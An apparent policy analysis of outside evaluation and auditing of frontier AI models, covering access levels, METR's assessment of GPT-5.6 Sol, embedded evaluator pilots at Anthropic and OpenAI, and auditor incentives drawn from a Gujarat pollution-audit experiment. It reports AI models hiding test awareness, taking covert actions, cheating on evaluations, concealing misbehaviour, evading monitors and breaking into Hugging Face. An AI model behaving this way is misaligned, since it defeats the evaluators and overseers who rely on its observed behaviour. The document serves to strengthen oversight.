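At AL1, testers use a helpful-only version of the model, so they do not mistake a refusal for a lack of ability. The model's written reasoning may also reveal that it is holding back or has recognised the test, if it writes this down. But testers who can only send queries may still fail to elicit the model's full abilities. AL1 reveals the fewest secrets, though a malicious tester could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack.

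AL2 removes more of the errors that matter for a capability threshold, because it allows fine-tuning, the most useful technique in AISI's auditing games.

Log-probabilities reduce random error. If a model has probability *p* of answering a multiple-choice question correctly, one sampled answer is simply right or wrong, whereas the log-probability reveals *p* itself. For a test of *N* questions drawn from a larger pool, the variance of the average score is:

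one sampled answer per question: [Var(*p*) + average of *p*(1 − *p*)] / *N*

log-probabilities: Var(*p*) / *N*

Suppose *p* averages 50% across the questions, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. With 100 questions, sampling one answer to each gives a standard error of 5 points, while using log-probabilities gives 3. Testers would need about 278 questions to get the standard error down to 3 points with single samples. Log-probabilities work best for short answers. Testers can't read the probability of completing a 32-step attack on a network from a single word, and a model that reasons before answering may reach a different answer each time, so they still need repeated attempts in these cases.

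The same log-probabilities can help an outsider work out the model's size and architecture. Fine-tuning also creates a risk, because an attacker could use a leaked dataset that unlocks dangerous behaviour. Charnock and colleagues nevertheless consider AL2 "clearly within reach", and companies have already given some testers parts of it.

AL3 lets testers look for signs that a model has recognised a test without writing that it has. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, which found unstated test awareness in 6.5% of cases and stated awareness in 0.8%. Apollo also describes an experiment in which researchers edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3. Removing passages about being tested raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%.

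These o3 results concern what a model tends to do and don't show that white-box access would have raised a capability score. Probes of internal activity also gave mixed results in AISI's games. The case for AL3 is therefore stronger for deception than for most capability thresholds, except where nobody can demonstrate a task well enough for fine-tuning.

At AL3, full transcripts would show whether staff ran three versions of a test and reported the lowest score, and details of the training data would help testers look for contamination. This level also puts the developer's secrets at the greatest risk, because access to activations and gradients makes it easier to reconstruct parts of the model, possibly including its weights. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model.

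Charnock and colleagues link their access levels to the EU's Code of Practice, which calls for "appropriate" access without specifying it, and treat AL1 as the minimum. Even that exceeds what many testers have received. Four working weeks is appropriate for most evaluations under the code, but Apollo and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues worked from public information, so companies may grant more access in private. Their scale grades time less finely than other aspects of access, since AL2 is described as having longer evaluation windows than AL1 but both have the same minimum.

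More of one kind of access can only partly make up for a shortage of another. Log-probabilities save time by reducing the number of samples a tester needs, but a complete description of the training data would not let a tester find a hidden trigger that shows up only in the model's internals.

### What the resulting finding is worth

A tester could have AL3 access to one model and still know nothing about a more dangerous model elsewhere in the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) instead grades the reliability of an audit's conclusion, using four AI Assurance Levels. The audits it describes cover the company's safety and security practices as well as its models.

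| Level | Duration | Access | Allowance for deception | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of one system, some internal information | Auditors take the company's statements largely at face value | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access, internal documents, interviews across the company | Auditors verify much directly but assume the company is not actively deceiving them | $1 million or more |
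| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, authority to examine any decision | Auditors can detect most concealment, but not the most sophisticated | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Auditors can detect deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Several million dollars a year |

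Brundage and colleagues called the costs very uncertain. They rated the best practice as of January 2026 at AAL-1, and counted METR's review of an Anthropic sabotage risk report among the first audits to reach that level. Most outside testers had only the same access as ordinary users. AAL-2 looked achievable by mid-2026 if companies invested in protecting their secrets and auditors standardised their methods. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible, and were tentatively projected for early 2027 and late 2027 respectively.

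The difference between AAL-1 and AAL-2 matters for a threshold finding. At AAL-1, an auditor might send queries for three weeks and report finding no evidence that the system can reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor would also rerun a sample of the company's own evaluations, check that the audited model was the one in use, and ask staff whether the company had followed its release procedure.

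The AL scale grades the access a tester receives, while the AAL scale grades how far someone else can rely on the tester's conclusion. They are easy to confuse because both rise with access. Six weeks of AL3 access to a single model would still give only limited assurance about the company if nobody could check which other models the company had. The scales' levels also don't match exactly. Brundage and colleagues include logits, the raw scores used to calculate a model's word probabilities, in their lowest level, while Charnock and colleagues class them as grey-box access.

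### METR's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 is a useful example because METR published what it received and how much control OpenAI had over the result. OpenAI provided the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version through a query interface, along with the model's raw reasoning. It also supplied a guide to setting up its Codex tools and updated its answers to a questionnaire from METR's earlier pilot of a Frontier Risk Report.

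Access to the model was therefore close to AL1, but without earlier checkpoints. METR mentions no fine-tuning, log-probabilities or activations. It also doesn't list any requests that OpenAI refused, so readers cannot tell whether METR chose to do without these kinds of access.

Its conclusions differ in how much they depend on OpenAI:

| METR's conclusion | METR's own evidence | What came from OpenAI |
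|---|---|---|
| The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic setup | Its test runs | Access to the model |
| The test gave no robust measure of the model's time horizon | Three very different estimates from the same runs | Access to the model |
| The model was not far beyond the state of the art and did not meet the Critical level for AI self-improvement | The long-term trend in AI capabilities | Other benchmark scores |
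| OpenAI would probably also detect more worrying forms of misalignment | Openly visible cheating in the tests | Reports of internal incidents and information about its monitoring |

The finding on the capability threshold, in the third row, relies partly on OpenAI's benchmark scores, and METR doesn't report rerunning the tests. If OpenAI had under-elicited the model, the error would have carried over into METR's finding.

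The last conclusion relies even more on the developer. METR was reassured that OpenAI had found and shared incidents of the model concealing misbehaviour, since this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring worked. However, Transformer reports that Apollo found GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned far less often than GPT-5.5 that it was being tested. The model may have recognised fewer tests, or recognised them without saying so. Its activations could help distinguish the two, but its written reasoning cannot. METR warned that later models might get better at evading the monitoring, and that no traditional test before release could rule this out.

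OpenAI's communications and legal teams also had to approve the post. METR understood informally that the teams would check only for confidential information, and it changed no conclusions in response to their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". On Brundage and colleagues' scale, the evaluation would provide limited assurance at most.

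Outsiders can also review the developer's reasoning. In May, METR (2026) published its assessment of the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February risk report. METR issued an original review and an updated one that anticipated revisions by Anthropic to the public report. A review like this can correct a weak argument without new access to the model, but this one appeared about three months after the report.

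### Leaks, duplicated work and delay

Developers have good reasons to worry about leaks. Apollo distinguishes two kinds of secret in *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026). Some information, such as training data or the model's written reasoning, is valuable mainly in bulk, so a developer can protect it by keeping it on its own machines and limiting how much leaves them. Other secrets, such as a new training method, fit into a few sentences that a tester can remember. Network controls can't contain these, so the main protection is a confidentiality agreement. The risk grows when the same testers work for several rivals, because they can accidentally pass on what they have learned.

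Charnock and colleagues propose many of the precautions that other industries use: temporary accounts that expire, access only to what each tester needs, duties split among several people, and records of who opened which file. An interface can let testers fine-tune a model or study its activations while the weights stay on the developer's servers. For the most sensitive material, testers can work on the developer's premises.

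Testers also need to protect their material, because a developer that learns the questions in an unpublished test can train on them. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that access arrangements have to protect both sides. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) examine how to do this when testers work remotely and need more than black-box access. One option is a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer where the test can run without either side seeing the other's material. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and AISI have tried this with software from the nonprofit OpenMined, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. CAISI began working with OpenMined on confidential evaluation in March, according to Edwards (2026) in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. Secure enclaves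 are promising for frontier models but are not yet a working solution.

A second objection, which is partly true, is that outsiders repeat work the developer can do better. Apollo concedes that developers know their own systems far better and already look for faults that make a product less useful. It sees more value in testing for problems that developers have little commercial reason to pursue, such as a model that hides its aims, and in specialists who can spread their work across several companies.

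A second evaluation has some value simply because it may catch what the first missed. If an internal team and an outside team each miss a hidden ability one time in five, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss it only one time in 25. The benefit shrinks if the outside team uses the developer's tools, prompts and scores, because the two teams will then tend to make the same mistakes.

The objection about delay is harder to dismiss. Twenty business days are 28 calendar days, about a quarter of the estimated 110 days between major releases. The developer's staff also have to supervise the work, and the model may change so much in that time that the results no longer apply to the released version. Standard terms would shorten negotiations, and a single liaison would save staff time. Testing earlier checkpoints during training would keep much of the work from delaying the release,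 though someone would still have to confirm the result on the final version.

### What a test of the final version misses

Critics of testing just before release argue that it comes too late and covers too little. The version that customers receive may be harmless while a more capable one is already in use inside the company. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July did so during an internal evaluation. Brundage and colleagues call it "portfolio blindness" when auditors examine the most visible system and treat it as representative of the company.

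A good test at the end of training can find a dangerous ability that appeared halfway through, because the ability will usually still be there. The main problem is that this is too late for a threshold that requires safeguards during development. AISI proposes testing at intervals throughout a model's life. It lists several occasions for a new test, including when a model in training passes the previous best on general benchmarks, when a released model gains a tool such as web search, and when outside research makes it possible to get more out of the model.

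Propensities raise a different problem, because signs that were visible during training may have disappeared by the end. Apollo argues that a final test will miss a model's hidden aims if the model is good at choosing when to act on them and its reasoning is too obscure for testers to predict its behavior in other situations. Earlier checkpoints might still show those aims openly. Apollo is "very uncertain" about this but considers it likely. It also plans to assess training runs itself, so it has an interest in such assessments becoming standard.

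It proposes deepening access in three steps. Outsiders would first test intermediate checkpoints, then inspect the training data and the tasks the model was rewarded for, and finally review the developer's record of what it changed during training and why. The record matters because a developer that repeatedly corrects whatever its monitors detect may end up with a model that no longer triggers them but still has the underlying problem. Nobody yet knows how much such correction is too much.

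To limit leaks, a pilot could use an old training run, or only the data between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently. As a first step, developers could immediately run an outside team's tests on their own checkpoints and send back the results. This would reveal few secrets, but the outsiders would have to trust the developer to choose the right checkpoints and return every result. Apollo prefers that testers have direct access to the checkpoints, so they can follow up a suspicious answer with questions the developer has not seen.

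## Placing outside evaluators inside the company

Testers who work remotely see only what the developer sends them. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators work inside the company, usually in its offices, with nearly the same access to internal systems, staff and documents as its employees. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies should host outside evaluators too.

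Having evaluators work on site can be safer for the developer than giving them remote access. A remote tester needs credentials that work over the internet, and a thief who stole them might be able to copy the model's weights or remove its safety controls. An evaluator using a company computer in a secure room avoids much of that risk. But people on site also pick up secrets by accident, for example by overhearing a conversation. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated work and making them wait before they can join a competitor. With strict enough terms, evaluators could pose less risk than the developer's own employees, who may be free to move straight to a competitor.

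### Seven choices to settle in advance

Charnock and colleagues set out seven questions that the developer and the evaluators should answer before an assessment begins.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of the company's internal AI agents; security controls and permissions for those agents; model alignment | At least these three areas |
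| How do they gather information? | Infrastructure, staff, documents | All three, on a par with employees who do similar work |
| How long does the assessment last? | A fixed period, a flexible period, or continuously | Continuously |
| When does it take place? | When the developer chooses, at regular intervals, after certain events, or unannounced | All the time, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
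| What terms apply? | Access rights, handling of secrets, independence, legal protections | Agree on all four beforehand |
| What becomes public? | Nothing, a statement that the review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Who deals with serious concerns? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, an oversight body such as the board, or a government body | A named senior employee, then the oversight body, and eventually government |

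The three areas in the first row are central to the risks from a developer's own use of its models. Evaluators can already study them, but not easily from outside the company. Charnock and colleagues leave out pre-release tests of a finished model because these usually need only a remote interface. Most dangerous-capability evaluations are of this kind, so the recommended minimum does not include checking whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

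Evaluators need several sources of information so they can check one against another. A document may describe how a safeguard should work, but testers have to try the safeguard to find out whether it does. The engineer who maintains it may also know of a gap that nobody wrote down. Charnock and colleagues want the developer to give evaluators whatever they request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and to share that reason with them.

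Charnock and colleagues favour continuous assessment because companies keep changing their agents' tools, permissions and monitoring, so findings soon go out of date. Short visits can also miss temporary faults. If evaluators spend three weeks a year on site, at a time unrelated to a two-week fault, their visit has only about a 10% chance of overlapping with it ((3 + 2)/52), though they may find traces of it in the logs later. Evaluators already on site can also check whether a fix works and start investigating an incident without first negotiating access. Where continuous assessment is not yet feasible, Charnock and colleagues would accept periodic visits of flexible length, with follow-ups after incidents, as a temporary substitute.

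Agreeing on terms early protects both sides, because the evaluators know what they will be able to see and the developer knows how they will handle its secrets. It also lets them plan for the possibility that a court will order them to disclose the findings. After a data breach at Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a security consultant's report. Charnock and colleagues also mention exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw before the evaluators publish. Such a clause might persuade a nervous company to take part, but it would bias the public record, because the company could cancel unfavourable reviews. This would give it much the same advantage as running three tests and reporting only the lowest score.

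Under one proposal, evaluators would keep editorial control over published reports, and the developer would have only a narrow right to redact sensitive information. This limit is meant to prevent the developer from removing a finding because it is embarrassing. The evaluators would also say whether any redaction affects their conclusions. Quarterly reports would be slightly more frequent than major model releases.

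The senior employee would be formally accountable for the company's response, so that the findings reach someone with the power to act on them. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to a body such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company would also publish which recommendations it plans to adopt. As the practice matures, Charnock and colleagues would bring in a government body for serious problems that the company's own governance has failed to fix.

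### The first pilots

The first embedded assessment of a frontier developer took place in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks testing some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a similar exercise from 21 July to 11 August. In both pilots, the evaluators found previously unknown vulnerabilities in the company's monitoring.

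At OpenAI, the two researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and their company-issued devices never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, and the evaluators could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. With a continuous assessment, they could have tested the fixes.

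METR and Redwood also investigated how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three researchers initially had two days on site and eventually got six. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They obtained a fuller set of transcripts after asking for one, but an estimated 10% of the agents' activity was still missing.

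The material included about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries. Reading the message-board entries alone, at one per second, would take 333 hours, while three people working eight hours a day for six days have 144. The researchers therefore delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, using roughly $400,000 in computing credits. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, later wrote that the agents' output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

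The investigation showed that outsiders could be brought into a company within weeks of an incident. But without access to the model, they could not repeat the attack under controlled conditions or find out what else the model could do, both of which were necessary to judge its abilities against a threshold.

### The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman followed. As late as 5 October, both companies were negotiating for strict editorial control over the evaluators' reports, according to two people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

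Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, METR, and the research laboratories Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares the three arrangements with the most detailed public terms. METR's terms at Anthropic come from NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Apollo's terms come from Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Transluce published its own terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

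| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people | Staff whom OpenAI must approve |
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Models and data | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, including at least one internal-only model; selected alignment tests and many past transcripts |
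| Staff and messages | Anthropic encourages employees to share information as they would with a colleague | Authorised employees only; no internal Slack | Authorised researchers only; no internal Slack |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance; METR can object in public | Confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information; Transluce can say whether this affected its conclusions |
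| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports, with limits on using what employees say | One report, with no results on internal-only models |

METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes closest to what Charnock and colleagues recommend. Anthropic withholds the model architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies, though it says it will generally try to share details when the need is great enough. The embedded team works separately from the rest of METR, so METR researchers on other Anthropic projects cannot see its work. This limits leaks, but colleagues outside the team cannot check its reasoning against the full evidence.

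Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and only METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Those in the lowest tier, including SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), but they had not settled many of the practical details when they announced the partnership.

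METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It can sample checkpoints and records from the run and set its own priorities within the agreed access, but OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is "less expansive" than METR had proposed. The two have also reached a preliminary agreement on another test of OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training. It will publish some findings but mainly report to OpenAI's researchers, so Mowshowitz compares its role to contract work.

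### The dispute over "employee-like" access

Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access", but Transluce, one of the four organisations that signed, says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its terms do include some protections. OpenAI isn't paying it, and it will report publicly which requests for further access OpenAI declined. The OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee will also receive the unredacted findings.

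Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none had access to internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes her as saying that these conversations matter because employees "help you find your blind spots". Apollo's terms require its evaluators to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any unauthorised employee who approaches them. An employee with something awkward to raise might therefore decide not to approach them.

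Apollo also cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says the team tested a model with outdated tools. Apollo could report this if it found the test settings in the records. If it did not, and OpenAI refused to confirm the claim, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how it limited its conclusions, but could not publish what the engineer had said. This rule guards against publishing a mistaken remark as fact, but it also gives OpenAI considerable control over information that employees know but nobody has recorded.

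Mother Jones argues that an assessment isn't truly independent if OpenAI decides much of what the evaluators may investigate. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the evaluators' own published terms support much of the criticism.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. It also pointed out that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not yet authorised. Anthropic had also written, on 18 September, that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see. But 27 days later it announced that METR had begun receiving employee-like access. The lack of a standard therefore explains why terms differ between companies, but not why OpenAI's terms fell short of Altman's promise.

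Outsiders had also begun proposing standards. The AI Evaluator Forum had published minimum operating conditions, which Transluce will use to document its own terms. In October, METR proposed that evaluators ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

OpenAI's better defence is that these are pilots. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow theirs with a broader assessment in early 2027, though they haven't finalised the details. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but considers Altman's pledge unmet. He notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from September, and didn't mention the pledge. If the 2027 assessment has similar limits, the current terms will be harder to regard as a first step.

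The companies also have to agree on how long they can delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before the findings become public. A delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but less so for a finding that a model has crossed a capability threshold, because publishing that finding need not reveal how to misuse the model, and outsiders may need to prepare.

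### What embedded evaluators can say about a threshold

Most of these assessments concern propensities and safeguards, so they are more useful after a developer has declared a threshold crossed and must show that its protections are good enough. For example, OpenAI's case for using Astra after rating it Critical relied partly on monitoring, which METR's planned second assessment is meant to test.

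Alignment work can still cast doubt on a finding that a model is below the threshold. If Apollo found that a model could hide its intentions from OpenAI's monitors, evaluators would have less reason to trust that model's low score on a cyber test. But this would not show that the model was above the threshold, and someone would still have to find out how well it could do on the test.

SecureBio's work at Anthropic bears more directly on a threshold. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, so it could find fault with the company's reasons for considering that risk acceptable. But Anthropic must approve publication, so it could keep an objection private. A published endorsement would still be informative, but if nothing appeared, outsiders could not tell whether SecureBio was still working or Anthropic had withheld permission. Anthropic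 says it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights after this review.

METR's analysis of how fast Anthropic's models are improving, published on 5 November, is the closest that outsiders have come to checking a threshold. Anthropic gave METR internal data over about 11 weeks and let it interview employees. This work was separate from the embedded programme. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the acceleration to help from AI.

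Anthropic's threshold for AI research is AI that doubles the pace at which capabilities improve, so METR's result sounds like a crossing. However, some of the acceleration may have come from other causes, such as more computing power, and AI was probably already helping a year earlier. Suppose the other causes alone would have made progress 1.3 times as fast. AI would then account for a factor of about 1.5 over the past year (2/1.3). The total effect of AI also depends on how much it was already helping at the start of that year:

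| Speed-up from AI a year earlier (invented) | Total speed-up from AI now | Against a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.7 times | Below |
| 1.4 times | 2.2 times | Above |

METR's headline result is compatible with either verdict. Choosing between them would take more detailed estimates of the acceleration and its causes, but Anthropic's redactions limited how much of that detail METR could report. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that "we redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. In his statement, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. Helping competitors go faster is a real safety concern, but the redactions mean that outsiders cannot check whether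 this threshold has been crossed from the public report alone.

METR's published estimate therefore doesn't settle either claim Anthropic made days later, in the Mythos 5.2 system card and the securities filing. McCandlish promised a further report on Anthropic's status under its policy, but Anthropic will write it itself.

METR's embedded team at Anthropic is in the best position to challenge a threshold decision. It has roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessors, and Anthropic cannot veto its findings on risk. The team could check the company's tests and publish what it found, but Anthropic would still make the official decision, even if the team concluded it was wrong. The team has only six people and cannot examine everything, so how much it can challenge depends largely on whether METR prioritizes checking threshold decisions over monitoring and alignment.

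None of the four assessments at OpenAI is designed to establish whether a model has reached the High or Critical level. METR's comes closest because METR can examine checkpoints and run elicitation experiments, but its purpose is to find misaligned behaviour. Transluce might find signs that an internal-only model is more capable than OpenAI has acknowledged. It could tell the Safety and Security Committee but could not publish what it found.

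Evaluators assessing whether a model has crossed a threshold would need a different brief, but not necessarily much more access. They could fine-tune a model of their choice on the company's machines, read the logs of every official test and apply a cut-off fixed in advance. Many capability tests can run through a remote interface, as Charnock and colleagues rightly say, but a remote tester cannot easily discover a run that the developer left out. The agreement would also have to let the evaluators publish whether the model crossed the cut-off, even if the developer redacted the test details and had never released the model.

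## Choosing, paying and regulating auditors so that they report truthfully

An auditor with good access may still report wrongly if its income or next invitation depends on what it finds. A developer that chooses its auditor, and sometimes pays it, can also decline to invite it back. Even METR, which takes no payment for its risk assessments, depends on developers for access.

### How findings can bend without anyone lying

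Testing a model involves many choices on which competent people disagree. For example, METR published three very different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, one for each way of scoring the runs in which the model cheated. An auditor who wanted to be hired again could have reported only the one the company preferred, and sincerely defended that choice.

Such an auditor might not notice the bias. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites work by Bazerman and colleagues suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. It also cites Strobl and Xia's comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency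 seemed to have more business at stake.

The company's choice of auditor can distort the record even if every auditor is impartial. Suppose half of all auditors are strict and report a borderline model as over the threshold 60% of the time, while the other half do so 20% of the time. If auditors were assigned at random, they would report a crossing in 40% of audits of borderline models. If the company instead kept each auditor until it reported a crossing, then picked a replacement at random, strict auditors would lose the job sooner. In the long run they would hold it only a quarter of the time, and the rate would fall to 30%. If the company could recognise lenient auditors in advance and hired only them, the rate would fall to 20%.

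Scope works in a similar way. A company that is confident about biology and nervous about hacking can commission an excellent audit of biology.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on correcting these incentives comes from pollution audits of factories in India. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly report from a certified auditor, whom the plant hires and pays. As safeguards, the rules already barred audit firms from working for the same plant more than three years in a row and required their teams to renew their certification every two years. Teams could also lose their certification for inaccurate reports.

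Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told Duflo and colleagues that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably skipping measurements.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly selected 233 plants for a reformed system and left the other 240 under the old one. The reform had four parts:

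- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Technical staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched these re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

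Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old system. Their results show how often each group of auditors wrongly reported that a plant was within the legal limit:

| Share of readings within the limit, all pollutants | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 84% | 67% |
| According to the re-checks | 56% | 62% |
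| False "compliant" reports (the difference) | 29 points | 5 points |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. If all the errors favoured the plants, auditors concealed roughly two out of three readings over the limit under the old system and about one in seven under the new one.

Under the old system, auditors reported 73% of airborne-particle readings as between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to pass without looking suspiciously clean. Re-checks found only 19% of readings in that range and 59% over the limit. Under the reform, auditors still reported 39% of readings in that range, compared with 14% in the re-checks, so some false reporting continued.

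Some firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at plants in the reformed system than at plants that hired them directly, so better auditors do not explain the improvement.

Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, average emissions at plants under the reformed system were 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. These plants risked the most from an accurate report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for large violations. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten.

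The experiment introduced all four parts together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If nobody checks the readings, a plant can undo the effect of a flat fee by paying the auditor on the side. If plants still choose their auditors, an auditor benefits from a reputation for leniency even when someone checks. Random assignment achieves little if the fee does not cover the measurements. Evidence from outside the randomised comparison suggests that paying for accuracy brought a further improvement in the second year.

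### Repeating a test of a model

AI auditors face almost the same conflict of interest, but the re-check carries over only partly. In Gujarat, a technician could return to the same chimney and measure the same pollutants with the same equipment. The nearest equivalent for AI is for a second team to rerun the auditor's tests on the same saved copy of the model. This is easier in one way, because the saved weights do not change, whereas a factory might run its filters harder on the day of a scheduled visit. A rerun would expose an auditor who had invented results or left some out.

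Having a second team repeat the audit with the same methods would not expose a test that was too weak to bring out the model's ability, because the second test would have the same weakness. The second team could use its own methods, but a higher score could then mean either that the first auditor was biased or that it was worse at elicitation. Pollution inspectors rarely face this problem, since they have a standard procedure for taking a sample.

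Chance also makes it harder to judge an auditor by a re-check. If a model's true success rate is 30% and two honest teams each make ten attempts, their results will differ by three or more successes about 22% of the time. Cutting an auditor's pay over such a gap would often punish bad luck. The Gujarat pay formula averaged the differences across an auditor's re-checked readings for nine pollutants, but an AI auditor may deliver only a few findings a year, which leaves less to average.

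A more promising way to score AI auditors is to test them on models in which someone has hidden an ability, as in AISI's auditing games. The organiser knows the right answer, so an auditor's licence or pay could depend on accuracy. The scoring would have to penalise false alarms as well as misses, because auditors paid only for catching dangerous models would have a reason to flag every model. These tests would also measure only how well auditors find planted abilities.

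Random assignment would need adjustment too. The Gujarat study had 42 audit firms in its first year, but few organisations can test frontier models thoroughly. They also specialise, so a random draw from all of them might assign a biology team to test a model's hacking ability. An outside body could still choose among the qualified teams in each field and rotate them.

The fall in emissions is the result least certain to carry over to AI. Gujarat's regulator could shut off a factory's electricity, but a finding that a model has crossed a threshold mostly triggers whatever the developer's own policy prescribes. More truthful reports might therefore change developers' behaviour less than they changed the factories'. Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors.

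### Payment, licensing and liability

The main ways of funding AI auditors differ in what the auditor stands to lose by delivering bad news:

| Arrangement | What an unwelcome finding could cost the auditor | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit that takes no fee | Future access | Needs money from elsewhere and may stay small |
| Firm that the developer pays | Future access and fees | Closest to the old system in Gujarat |
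| Government institute | Political support, and access where testing is voluntary | Officials may interfere or keep the methods secret |
| Common fund that assigns auditors | Little, if developers cannot veto the choice | Someone independent has to run it |

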